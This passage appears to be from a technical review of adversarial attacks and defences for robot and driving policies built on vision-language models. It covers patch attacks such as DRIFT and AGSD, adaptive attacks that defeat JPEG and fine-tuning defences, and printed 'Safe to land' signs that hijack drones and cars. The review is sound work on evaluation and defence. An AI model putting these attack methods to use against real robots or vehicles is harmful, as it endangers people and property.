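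"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was not among the seven. It kept 47% accuracy on a data set of small photographs when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255 of its range.

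The paper also lists five warning signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Even an unlimited change to the image does not bring success down to zero.
- Random guessing turns up harmful images that the gradient-based search missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more effective.

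A model that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it doesn't cover every case.

A sound test therefore uses an adaptive attack, which is optimised against the model with its defence in place. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which covers chatbot defences, draws the same lesson from the history of image models and concludes that nobody should call a defence robust after testing it only on a fixed set of attacks.

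### Three policies under the same attacks

Trinh and colleagues tested three policies that differ in how they reason before acting. OpenVLA-OFT outputs its actions directly. DeepThinkVLA, with about three billion parameters, first writes a short plan in words. RD-VLA, with half a billion, reasons without words by passing its internal numbers through the same layers twelve times. Each policy attempted each of the 40 tasks in the four LIBERO suites five times with each of three random seeds, so every figure below averages 600 attempts. The random noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 51 of the 255 brightness levels, and the PGD attacks take ten steps.

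| Change to the camera images | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (images made on DeepThinkVLA) |
| PGD, 4/255 | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT and DeepThinkVLA both tolerate random noise well, and the small difference between them is not statistically significant. Under PGD at 8/255, which makes changes less than a sixth as large as the noise, they are 32 points apart. Their noise tolerance would not have predicted which one resists an attack better.

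The FGSM results for OpenVLA-OFT show how misleading a weak attack can be. The model's success rate was 83.8% at 4/255, 83.5% at 8/255, 84.5% at 16/255 and 78.8% at 32/255. A larger budget hardly helped the attacker, which is one warning sign of a weak attack. FGSM alone would rank OpenVLA-OFT well above DeepThinkVLA, but an attack with ten smaller steps reverses that order. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the loss curves sharply around the image, which would weaken a one-step attack.

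They also checked for gradient masking, but not very thoroughly. They averaged the gradient over two slightly shifted copies of each image, while researchers usually use eight to sixteen, and this lowered success under PGD by only 1.7 points on average. A random search without gradients left OpenVLA-OFT at 95.5%, but the search had only 100 tries per attack, whereas AutoAttack allows 5,000. They write in the main text that the checks refute masking, but acknowledge in an appendix that the checks are "not airtight".

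There is more reason to doubt DeepThinkVLA's figures. At 4/255, ten steps of PGD did no more damage than one step of FGSM (75.5% against 75.0%), although a search with more steps should do better. In a separate experiment, Trinh and colleagues also required PGD to keep the robot's actions normal enough to escape a monitor. DeepThinkVLA's success on the Object suite then fell from 68.0% to 48.7%. An attack with an added restriction should not beat one without it, so the original search must have missed worse images. Part of the problem may be that, at least for FGSM, Trinh and colleagues computed the gradient with the written plan for the unaltered image held fixed, although the policy writes a new plan once the image changes. DeepThinkVLA may still be the most robust of the three, but 49.8% is an upper bound, and probably a loose one.

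RD-VLA's success rate under FGSM (65.2%) is higher than DeepThinkVLA's (55.8%) only because Trinh and colleagues generated the adversarial images on DeepThinkVLA and transferred them to RD-VLA. When PGD used RD-VLA's own gradients, it reduced RD-VLA's success to zero even at 4/255. Running four, eight or twelve rounds of reasoning changed the error in RD-VLA's final action by less than 1%, so the weakness seems to lie in the encoder or in the result to which the rounds quickly settle, rather than in each round magnifying the error. DeepThinkVLA's tolerance of noise doesn't come from its plan, since it still scored 91.2% under noise with the plan removed. Only one policy represents each style of reasoning, and the policies also differ in size and training, so the results are better evidence about these three policies than about reasoning in general.

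### When an attack improves a policy

Trinh and colleagues also attacked the original OpenVLA on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark. On one task, picking up a drinks can, the policy succeeded 10% of the time without an attack. Its success rate rose by 28 percentage points under FGSM and by 33 under PGD.

Attacks like these push the policy away from the action it would otherwise have taken, which does harm when that action is usually right. A policy that fails nine times in ten is probably repeating the same mistake, such as closing the gripper in the wrong place, so almost any change gives it a chance to succeed. Its score also has much more room to rise than to fall. The usual measures then give absurd results. Success rose from 10% to 43% under attack, so the relative drop, (10 − 43)/10, is −330%. Trinh and colleagues left the task out of their comparison, and attack results are hard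 to interpret for any policy that rarely succeeds without an attack.

### π0 and the first denoising step

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, call the robustness of flow-matching policies such as π0 "largely illusory" and blame the attacks that earlier researchers used. π0 has two of the features that make gradients hard to use, although nobody designed it as a defence. Its starting numbers are random, and its ten steps form a loop. Each one, called a denoising step, updates a draft of the action chunk:

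A_next = A + (1/10) · v(A, o)

Here A is the current draft, o is what the robot observes, and v, the velocity, is the learned direction. The DRIFT attack looks only at the first step, where the draft is still pure noise ε, and searches for

the patch δ that maximises E[ ‖ v(ε, o ⊕ δ) − v(ε, o) ‖² ]

The patch stays in view during all ten steps, but the search accounts for its effect on only one. The first step covers only about a tenth of the way from noise to action, so an error there matters mainly because every later step starts from the wrong place. To test this, Tae and Lee showed the network the patch during a single early step and the clean image during the rest. The velocity error shrank at first, then grew about threefold.

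Optimising a patch for several steps instead of only the first made the attack weaker. A patch optimised for the first step alone broke 99.8% of the tasks that π0 could otherwise do, while patches optimised for the first three or five steps broke 77.5% and 79.7%. This happens because the gradients for different steps conflict. A pixel change that pushes the first step off course often brings the last step back towards its normal value, so their contributions partly cancel when added. Over all ten steps, the sum is only 45% as long as it would be if every gradient pointed the same way. When Tae and Lee removed the conflicting parts of the gradients, the five-step attack's success rate rose from 77% to 100% in a follow-up test, which supports this explanation.

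Each patch was placed over the gripper in the wrist camera's picture and optimised on the Spatial suite only. The table gives the share of otherwise solvable tasks that each patch made the model fail, averaged over four suites. The patches for π0 were 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, except for EDPA's, which needed to be 64 by 64. All the patches for π0.5 were 64 by 64.

| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
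|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Attack on the final action (Wang, Han and colleagues) | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Attack on the encoder (EDPA) | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

With the DRIFT patch in view, π0 closed its gripper within the first seven movements, long before it was near anything. Over five recorded episodes, its closest approach to the object averaged about 19 centimetres. A random patch had little effect, so the failures came from the DRIFT pattern rather than from covering part of the image.

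The older attack's overall figure of 30.5% on π0.5 doesn't show how much the results varied between runs. On the Spatial suite, its three runs averaged 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2, which is consistent with one run that broke nearly every task and two that broke almost none. A single run could easily have made π0.5 look either robust or highly vulnerable.

Tae and Lee present their result as a correction to Guo and colleagues' ranking, but the two teams measured different things. Guo and colleagues drew their image disturbances at random or by simple rules and included no optimised image attack, so their finding that π0 tolerates blur and poor lighting still stands. DRIFT overturns only the idea that π0 and π0.5 resist patches, and only for an attacker who has the policy's weights. A patch made for π0 broke at most 8.9% of π0.5's tasks, and one made for π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's.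 Tae and Lee also ran all their experiments in simulation, with the patch pasted into the same place in every image. A real sticker on the gripper might work, because the gripper stays in roughly the same place in a wrist camera's view, but they did not print one.

They also tried a simple defence, compressing each camera image as a JPEG, which removes much of the fine detail. At a quality setting of 50, the original patch broke only 2% of tasks, but a new patch optimised with the compression included in the search broke 28.7%. Compression does help, but the first test greatly overstated how much, and a stronger adaptive attack might break even more tasks.

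## Why results on still images do not settle how a robot behaves

The last premise of the transfer argument is that a robot will complete its task if each of its decisions is robust. Tests of hardened encoders don't measure task completion. In these tests, LLaVA receives one image and gives one answer, which the researcher marks right or wrong. A robot makes a series of decisions, and each one moves the arm and so changes the next image the robot receives.

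### One control cycle

Take an arm that has to put a bowl in a drawer. Its cameras record the scene, the policy turns the images into a command, the motors carry out the command, and the cameras record the scene again. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, meaning the positions of the arm, the bowl and everything else. One cycle then has three lines:

o_t = camera(s_t)

a_t = π(o_t ⊕ δ_t, ℓ)

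s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)

Here o_t is the camera image, δ_t is what the attacker adds to it, ℓ is the instruction, π is the policy, a_t is the command, and F is the physics that turns a command into a new state. A still-image test covers only the middle line, on images chosen beforehand.

Suppose an attack makes the gripper stop two centimetres to the left of the bowl. The next image shows the gripper in a position that appeared in no demonstration, so the policy's next command may be worse, and errors accumulate. The same image also shows that the gripper is still empty, so the policy may recover. If the gripper had stopped only a few millimetres off, it would probably have picked up the bowl anyway, because a movement tolerates small errors in a way that a one-word answer does not.

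A robot may also have several cameras. A test with one picture can't show whether a clean view from one camera makes up for a corrupted view from another, as it often did in the tablecloth experiments. An attacker who controls the camera feed can also choose the change δ_t at each time step after seeing how the arm responded to the last one.

A robot also has to act in time, while a model answering questions about photographs has no such deadline. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle and chooses a path through it, and a delay in carrying out the command then leaves too little time to stop.

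### Accumulated error and recovery

The theory of imitation learning has an old result about how errors add up. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a policy influences its own future inputs, which ordinary training ignores. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the resulting bound as

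J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

T is the number of steps in the task. J(π) is the total cost of the policy π over those steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and π* is the expert who gave the demonstrations. The error rate ε is the per-step probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. It is unrelated to the pixel budget, which is also written ε.

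The bound grows with the square of the task length T because it allows for a policy that never recovers from its first error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal argument. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a policy that never recovers loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. The first error can come at any of T steps and lead to the loss of up to T steps, so the expected loss is at most of the order of εT². For T = 50 and ε = 0.02, the exact sum is about 19 lost steps. The bound gives 50, which is uninformative because a policy can't lose more steps than the task has. The bound describes how fast the loss can grow with task length, but it is a poor forecast for any particular robot.

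If the policy can recover, the growth is much slower:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always repair the damage within three steps, u would be about 3, and the expected loss in the example would be at most 3 × 50 × 0.02 = 3 steps. If the bowl rolls off the table, even the expert can't recover. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

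The two formulas also define ε differently. In the first, it is the error rate in situations from the expert's demonstrations, and in the second, the error rate in situations the policy itself gets into. A benchmark of recorded images measures the first kind, even when it is used to compute robust accuracy. An encoder that is stable on pictures of well-executed grasps could still do badly on pictures of an arm that has already drifted off course.

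Ross and colleagues proposed a training method for this problem, called DAgger. The policy acts, an expert gives the correct action for every situation the policy reached, and engineers add these examples to the training data and train the policy again. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to teach one program to steer in a racing game and another to play Super Mario. But according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, access to such an expert brings no improvement over plain imitation in some worst cases.

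Robot benchmarks measure completed tasks, not lost steps. Suppose a task takes 50 decisions, each with an independent 2% chance of an error that ruins the attempt. The robot then succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. A second robot that makes errors equally often but recovers from four in five has only a 0.4% chance of a fatal error per decision, so it succeeds with probability 0.996⁵⁰, or 82%. A still-image test would give both robots the same score of 98%.

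Under the ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 that Trinh and colleagues ran, OpenVLA-OFT completed 18.2% of its tasks. If an attempt takes 35 decisions, the most that fit into 280 steps when each decision covers eight steps, and fatal errors occur independently, then each decision must have gone well about 95% of the time, because 0.952³⁵ is roughly 0.18. On still images, 95% robust accuracy would be excellent, far above anything the hardened versions of LLaVA achieved, but a robot with that success rate per decision would fail about four tasks in five.

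Errors are probably not independent under attack, because a patch that misleads the policy in one frame is likely to mislead it in the next, which looks almost the same. In the extreme case, all the wrong decisions would fall in the same 5% of attempts, and the robot would complete the other 95%. So 95% accuracy per decision is compatible with success rates from 18% to 95%, and premise 5 doesn't follow from robust accuracy alone. It also requires that the errors be mostly recoverable or clustered in a few attempts. A certificate that covers each decision separately has the same limitation.

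Action chunks also affect how errors accumulate. A policy that carries out eight actions before it processes a new image makes fewer decisions, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. But it also has fewer chances to detect one, and each wrong decision affects eight actions instead of one.

### When many wrong pixels barely move the arm

A robot can also be more robust than still-image tests suggest. DeepThinkVLA, for example, completed nearly as many tasks when heavy noise altered almost every pixel of its images as it did without noise.

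This is partly because a movement can tolerate small errors. If each number in a command ranges from −1 to 1, each of OpenVLA's 256 bins is about 0.008 wide. If an attack shifted every number by five bins, the policy would score zero on any test that requires the recorded token, but each number would be off by only about 0.04.

Trinh and colleagues measured how much command error a policy can tolerate by adding random noise to the commands while leaving the images unchanged. They added noise to the six position and orientation values but not to the gripper command. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, all three of their policies still completed at least 76% of tasks. With 0.5, none completed more than 9%. Somewhere between these two levels, the errors become too large for the policy to correct when it sees the next image.

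How much error a robot can make before it fails depends on the task and the moment. An arm crossing an empty table has centimetres to spare, while one lowering a bowl into a drawer may have only millimetres. The experiment left out the gripper, which has hardly any tolerance for error because opening at the wrong moment drops the bowl.

Random noise is also a mild disturbance for an arm because successive errors partly cancel. If each command is a small displacement, 50 random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 add up to about 0.1 × √50, or 0.7. Fifty errors of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 5, seven times as much. Errors add up the same way across pixels in the linear bowl detector. A policy that looks again after every movement will correct some of the drift in both cases, but it has much more to correct when an attacker chooses the direction. The 76% is therefore a fair measure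 of tolerance for worn motors, but it overstates tolerance for attacks.

### The same driving models scored in both ways

Few researchers have tested the same attack on the same model in both open and closed loop. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) did so with two NVIDIA driving models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Both take camera images and a text prompt, write a short line of reasoning, such as "slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle", and then output a path for the car. The attack corrupts the text with random capitals, scrambled words and typos but leaves the images unchanged, so it tests the effect of the loop but not the robustness of the vision encoders.

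In the open-loop test, the researchers tried up to 100 corruptions of the text on each of 195 recorded scenes. They counted a success if any one of them made the predicted path worse by more than a metre on average. In the closed-loop test, they let the models drive through 50 simulated scenes and corrupted the text once at random each time a model ran, without searching for a harmful version.

| What the attack changed | Alpamayo 1, open loop | Alpamayo 1, closed loop | Alpamayo 1.5, open loop | Alpamayo 1.5, closed loop |
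|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's path | 34% | 72% | 12% | 48% |
| The content of the reasoning | 76–89% | 48–62% | 42–63% | 40–44% |

An attacker with 100 tries did better than one with a single random try at attacking the car's reasoning, but much worse at attacking its path. Small deviations that would not count as a successful attack on a single prediction can carry the car further and further from where it should be.

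However, some of the rise comes from the scoring. A closed-loop attack succeeded if the car's extra distance from its reference position averaged above a threshold over any stretch of consecutive steps, and a whole drive contains many such stretches. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtracted the deviation of an undisturbed drive to remove the model's ordinary drift, but two undisturbed drives can also differ by chance. The open-loop score also uses predicted paths, while the closed-loop score uses actual positions. So the jump from 34% to 72% doesn't mean that closing the loop doubled the danger.

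Crashes are a more direct measure, and their number changed much less. An attack success rate of 72% corresponds to 36 of the 50 drives, but Alpamayo 1 had only about three or four more collisions when the text was corrupted. Alpamayo 1.5 left the road so often without any attack that it did so less often under some corruptions. A deviation from the planned path therefore does not necessarily cause an accident, just as a wrong token does not necessarily cause a failed grasp.

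The experiment also found that the search for corruptions at least doubled the length of Alpamayo 1's written reasoning in 25% of scenes. The time the model needs grows in proportion to that length, so a car could reach the right decision too late to use it, a harm that accuracy doesn't measure.

### Attacks that follow the robot

Printed patches laid on a table stay the same for the whole attempt, but *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tests an attacker who computes a new change each time the robot takes in new camera images. The targets are world-action models, robot policies that also learn to predict what the cameras will record next. The attacker intercepts the images from all the cameras, tries small changes on the policy, and passes on the version that alters its commands most. This takes 17 runs of the policy for each new set of images and no access to its weights. The changes stay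 within about 8/255.

On LIBERO, the success rate of one model fell from 96.5% to 43.1% over 800 attempts. The failures were often gradual. In one recorded attempt, the arm began sensibly, drifted, knocked over nearby objects and failed to grasp the second object it was supposed to move. Over many attempts, the total change to the commands was larger in failures than in successes. This is consistent with accumulated error, but the larger changes could also result from the arm going off course, if an arm in an unfamiliar position is easier to disturb.

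The failures also clustered by task. The attacked model completed at most a quarter of its attempts on 17 of the 40 tasks, so its average completion rate of 43.1% describes few tasks well. A robot's owner would want to know which tasks are fragile, and an average over images gives even less information about that.

As a control, Li, Yang and Wang tested random changes of the same size as their attack. For a second model, which predicts images and actions together, the attack lowered success from 98.1% to 61.5%, but the random changes lowered it to 71.0%, so roughly three quarters of the drop would have happened without any optimisation. A stronger attack, computed from that model's gradients, lowered success to 49.2%. The results also depended heavily on the benchmark, and the attack that lowered the first model's success by 53 points on LIBERO lowered it by only eight on RoboTwin, another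 set of simulated tasks.

The attack method is currently too slow for a real arm, which would keep moving during the search instead of pausing as the simulator does. With the second model, the search took 2.6 seconds per observation at its smallest setting and 29 seconds at its largest, although the researchers' record-keeping accounts for some of that time.

Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, did the slow computation before the attack by preparing four patches, one each to push a robot forwards, backwards, left and right. During the attack, a person watches the robot and presses keys to switch between the patches. Like π0, the policies they attacked generate actions by diffusion or flow matching, but they are much smaller and not built on a VLM. The patches are inserted digitally into the camera feed, cover a quarter of the picture and change each brightness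 value by up to 64/255.

One of their experiments tested how much an attacker gains by reacting to the robot. In a simulated task where the policy pushes a T-shaped block, they held a single patch in place for 150 steps and measured how far the robot strayed sideways from the intended direction. The robot drifted quickly, but when an operator could switch between the same patches, it stayed close to its course in all four directions. Errors accumulate for the attacker as they do for the robot, and both can correct them by observing again and adjusting.

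The patches didn't have to shift every prediction to control the robot. In a simulated indoor navigation task, a patch shifted the policy's output in the intended direction in only 66% to 70% of individual predictions, where chance is 50%. Yet four researchers acting as operators steered the robot to a target they chose in all 40 attempts. They also succeeded in all 40 attempts at each of the other three tasks, one of which used a real wheeled robot. A still-image test would have rated some of these patches as weak attacks.

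Yin and colleagues also compared their method with patches trained to copy what the policy would do if its goal were somewhere else. These patches failed in all 160 attempts. However, when the researchers moved the goal in the block task, the policy did not reach it once in 40 attempts, so the patches had no useful behaviour to copy. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of how much reacting helps than the experiment on drift.

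A sticker can't change its pattern as the situation changes. A screen in the robot's view might be able to, but Yin and colleagues leave physical versions of the attack to future work.

### A drone, two roofs and a sign

Some closed-loop results appear to show directly that the loop makes an attack stronger. The attack in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) misleads vision-language models with readable signs instead of noise or patches. In the landing test, a drone has to choose the safer of two roofs, and the attacker puts a sign on the dangerous one. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that the attack worked 68.1% of the time, and that success "jumped to 92 percent" in a closed simulation loop.

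The two tests differ in much more than the control loop. For the first, Burbano and colleagues collected images from a simulator in which one roof was crowded with people and the other was empty, then asked the model which roof was safe and counted its answers. For the second, they used another simulator, in which the dangerous roof had debris on it instead of people, and counted actual landings. The sign in this test said "Safe to land". Without it, the drone always chose the clear roof.

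The 68.1% figure is doubtful. It appears in the introduction to *CHAI*, but the detailed results give 72.75% for GPT-4o and 66.4% for the open model InternVL2.5. The GPT-4o figure has a spread of about seven points either way, and the 92% figure has no stated margin.

Any of these differences, including the sign alone, could account for the gap. With GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words succeeded in 6% of cases, even in optimised colours. Signs with well-chosen words succeeded in 26% of cases in plain black and white and 73% in optimised colours. A model might also accept a written assurance about debris more readily than one about a crowd of people.

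The second test may also have only a limited feedback loop. The researchers replayed the same flight path in every run, so the drone's decisions apparently did not affect what it saw on the approach. The drone essentially makes one choice between two roofs, with little room for errors to accumulate or for it to recover. The 92% result shows that the sign still works from a moving camera, at changing heights and angles, and that the model's answer leads to a landing, but not that feedback helped the attacker.

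The test with a real vehicle has a similar limit, because the researchers appear to have scored single commands given for photographs from the car's camera, not whole drives. They put printed signs in front of a small robotic car whose way was blocked. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. In one answer, it noted a possible collision, read the sign and told the car to go ahead.

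Burbano and colleagues optimised some adversarial signs for a single drone-landing image and others for a whole set. The single-image signs succeeded 84% of the time on the images they were made for but only 48% on new ones. The signs made for a whole set succeeded 73% of the time on those images and 71% on new ones. An attacker with a physical sign can't know exactly what the camera will record on the approach, so an attack tuned to one still image can look considerably stronger than it would be against a drone in flight.

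## Adversarial training applied to a robot policy, and its costs

FARE and the other hardened encoders learned to resist faint noise on web photographs, but a robot's camera is more likely to record a printed pattern on a table. Engineers can try to close that gap by repeating adversarial training on the robot's own images, with patches in place of noise. A policy trained this way no longer relies on premise 4 of the transfer argument, which assumes that training against noise also protects against patches. However, it still relies on its training to protect against attacks that the training didn't include.

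### Training an encoder on patched images

Xu and colleagues, who devised the EDPA attack, also use it as a source of training examples. They start from a policy that already performs the robot's tasks and keep a frozen copy of its vision encoder. They fill a patch with random pixels and then repeat three steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded camera images with their instructions.
2. Change each brightness value in the patch by 2/255 in the direction that does more damage to the embeddings, and paste the patch onto the images.
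3. Adjust the encoder so that it gives the patched images the embeddings they would have had without the patch.

The loss in the third step is

L = α · ‖E(v) − E_org(v)‖² + (1 − α) · ‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E_org(v)‖²

Here E is the encoder being trained, E_org is the frozen copy, v is the camera image, δ is the patch, and α is 0.5. The language model and the action head stay unchanged, since the encoder's output should hardly change.

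The second term works like FARE's loss, with a patch in place of noise. FARE needs no separate term for unaltered images because its range of allowed noise includes zero. A patch almost always changes the image, so Xu and colleagues need the first term to keep the embeddings of ordinary images from shifting.

The search for harmful images also takes much less computation than FARE's, because Xu and colleagues take only one step per batch, on a single patch that all the images share. But a brightness value in the middle of the range needs about 64 such steps to reach black or white, so a new patch stays close to random noise at first. Every 1,000 steps they replace the patch with random pixels so that the encoder doesn't adapt to one pattern. A run of 50,000 steps therefore trains the encoder on 50 patches at every stage of their development.

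Some of these patches cover the object the robot has to pick up, such as a bowl. The loss then trains the encoder to embed the image as if the bowl were still visible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm the encoder. Their recorded images don't include object positions, so the patches aren't placed to avoid the objects.

### Results against the attack used in training

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the original OpenVLA completed none of its LIBERO tasks with an EDPA patch in view. After the fine-tuning, it completed 34% on average. Success also rose against two attacks that target the robot's actions and were not included in the training, from under 3% to 22% with one and to 39% with the other. Random patches became almost harmless, and success without any patch fell by only about 1.5 points.

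Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, applied the same fine-tuning to OpenVLA-OFT, which uses a main camera and a wrist camera. They trained a separate defended policy for each LIBERO suite and tested it on that suite, running 500 episodes for each reported figure. For the last column, they optimised new patches against the defended policy, again for 50,000 steps.

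| Suite | Policy | No patch | Main camera patched | Wrist camera patched | Both patched | Both, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Undefended | 97.2% | 88.8% | 61.4% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal | EDPA fine-tuning | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long | Undefended | 93.2% | 68.4% | 48.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long | EDPA fine-tuning | 92.6% | 86.8% | 90.8% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

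Against the old patches, the defended policies do nearly as well as they do with no patch. New patches lower the Goal policy's success rate by 11 percentage points and the Long policy's by 41, about half of its success rate without a patch. Some of that difference comes from task length. A Goal episode allows at most 38 decisions of eight actions each, and a Long episode allows 65. If fatal errors were independent and equally likely at every decision, a policy that completes 85.4% of attempts with 38 decisions would complete about 76% with 65. The Long policy's success rate fell well below that, so its individual decisions were probably less reliable as well.

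Even 43.8% is only an upper bound on worst-case success, because the new patches still aim to distort the encoder's embeddings, as EDPA does, and the training teaches the encoder to resist exactly that. An attack that targets the robot's actions directly might do more harm. This matters most for π0, because EDPA is a weak attack on it and breaks far fewer of its tasks than Tae and Lee's DRIFT patch does. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised π0's success under EDPA patches from 49.6% to 89.4% on Goal and from 32.8% to 72.6% on Long.

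The defence recovered less of the lost performance on a real arm than in simulation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran π0 on PiPER, a small tabletop robot, with four tasks and 100 trials for each task and condition. Success averaged 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with a printed EDPA patch in view. Fine-tuning raised success with the patch to 48.5%, recovering about three fifths of the loss. In simulation, fine-tuning on the Goal suite recovered about nine tenths.

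### An attack the training did not include

EDPA fine-tuning trains the encoder to produce the right numbers for the whole image, but a policy doesn't use all parts of the image equally. When the language model computes an action, it gives each image square an attention weight that sets how much the square contributes. A few squares that show the gripper and the target object may matter far more than the rest.

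Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, built an attack around this. Their method, AGSD, looks for a patch that maximises a weighted sum of three things:

0.8 · (attention that the action tokens give to the patch) + 0.5 · (change in how well the image matches the instruction) + 0.2 · (change in the image's embedding)

The last two resemble EDPA's objectives, and the first is new. During the search they randomly rotate, shift, rescale and tilt the patch, as is usual for printed patches. The finished patch covers 5% of the image. It made the undefended OpenVLA fail every episode on all four suites, and OpenVLA-OFT fail at least 93.6% of episodes on each. In a plot of an attacked episode, the attention collapsed onto the patch and stayed there.

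Their defence, SARF, also changes only the vision encoder and also compares it with a frozen copy that receives clean images. Its loss has three terms:

L = 0.5 · L_feat + 1.0 · L_attn + 0.3 · L_geo

- L_feat is small when each image square's embedding points in the same direction as the frozen copy's.
- L_attn compares how the action tokens spread their attention over the image in the two models, and is zero when the spread is identical.
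- L_geo compares how similar each pair of squares is to each other, and counts a pair heavily only if the instruction's words draw attention to both squares. Two squares with attention weights of 0.9 count as (0.9 × 0.9)² = 0.66, and two with weights of 0.1 count as 0.0001, so the table top hardly matters.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues, with the same lead author, compared SARF with EDPA fine-tuning on the original OpenVLA. Again, each defended policy was tested on the suite it had trained on.

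| Suite | Policy | No patch | EDPA patch | AGSD patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Undefended | 79.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Goal | EDPA fine-tuning | 77.2% | 60.4% | 2.8% |
| Goal | SARF | 79.0% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| Long | Undefended | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long | EDPA fine-tuning | 51.0% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| Long | SARF | 53.4% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

EDPA fine-tuning gives OpenVLA almost no protection against AGSD, although both attacks place a small square pattern in the same camera image. So adversarial training on patches protects against the patches that its search could find, and perhaps some similar ones, but not against patches in general.

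The 60.4% in the table is uncertain. Xu and colleagues tested the same defence on the same suite with an EDPA patch and measured 26.1%. The teams may have optimised their patches against different versions of the policy, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues do not explain the gap. The conclusion about coverage holds with either figure, since both are far above 2.8%.

SARF's ablation supports the idea that AGSD exploits attention. On the Spatial suite, the policy completed 83.0% of episodes under AGSD with the full method and 12.5% without the attention term, while success on clean images stayed the same. With the attention term alone, it completed 45.6% under AGSD, but success on clean images fell from 85.6% to 65.3%. The other two terms seem to keep the encoder close enough to the original for the rest of the policy to work.

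SARF may be less robust than its results suggest. One team designed both the attack and the defence, and the defence stabilises almost exactly the quantities that the attack disturbs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues did optimise a new AGSD patch against the SARF-trained policy, which still completed 73.5% of Goal episodes and 43.2% of Long ones. But these rates are almost identical to the table's 73.0% and 43.2%, which come from patches optimised against the undefended policy. An attack tuned to the defence should do more damage, as it did for OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA fine-tuning, where success fell by 11 and 41 points. Either the new search was too weak to exploit the remaining vulnerabilities, or the later paper reused figures from the earlier one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues leave attacks by other teams to future work.

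SARF did work on the PiPER arm, where every policy faced the same patch. Over three tasks with 100 trials each, the undefended OpenVLA succeeded in 72.0% of trials without a patch and 23.0% with a printed AGSD patch. With the patch, EDPA fine-tuning raised the success rate to 40.7% and SARF raised it to 65.0%. EDPA fine-tuning did much better here than in simulation, where AGSD reduced its success rate to almost zero. Printing probably weakens the pattern, so a defence that fails against the digital patch may still help against the printed one.

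### Training on many disturbances at once

If training protects mainly against what it contains, one response is to put more into it. Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA adds two terms to π0's ordinary loss:

L = L_π0 + L_in + L_out

L_π0, the ordinary loss, measures how far the network's predicted direction is from the direction that leads to the demonstrated action.

L_out applies adversarial training to the robot's actions instead of its images. PGD searches for the change to the demonstrated action, of at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, that raises the loss most. The policy then trains on both the original and the altered action. Guo and colleagues compare the effect to label smoothing, a standard way to make a network less confident in any single answer.

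L_in trains the policy to produce the same action when something has disturbed its inputs, for instance by rotating the picture, adding noise or rewording the instruction. Since the list of disturbances is long, the method has to choose which one to train on at each step. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which slot machine to play. At training step n it picks the disturbance ω with the highest value of

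r(ω) + c · √(ln n / n_ω)

Here r(ω) is how much the disturbance has recently raised the loss, n_ω is how often the method has chosen it, and c sets how much the method explores. After 1,000 steps, a disturbance tried ten times gets a bonus of 0.83c, and one tried 400 times gets 0.13c. The method therefore chooses harmful disturbances often but never drops any disturbance for good. Training also adds PGD noise of up to 8/255 to the images.

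Adversarial training raised π0's average success on LIBERO across 17 disturbances from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without disturbances barely changed (96.0% before, 95.5% after). Most of the gain came from disturbed images, such as those with dead pixels, where success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. Success when the arm's movement was disturbed rose by only 8 points on average. A version that picked input disturbances at random and left out the worst-case terms averaged 61.8%, slightly worse than no extra training. It improved on dead pixels but lost more than 22 points on misleading instructions.

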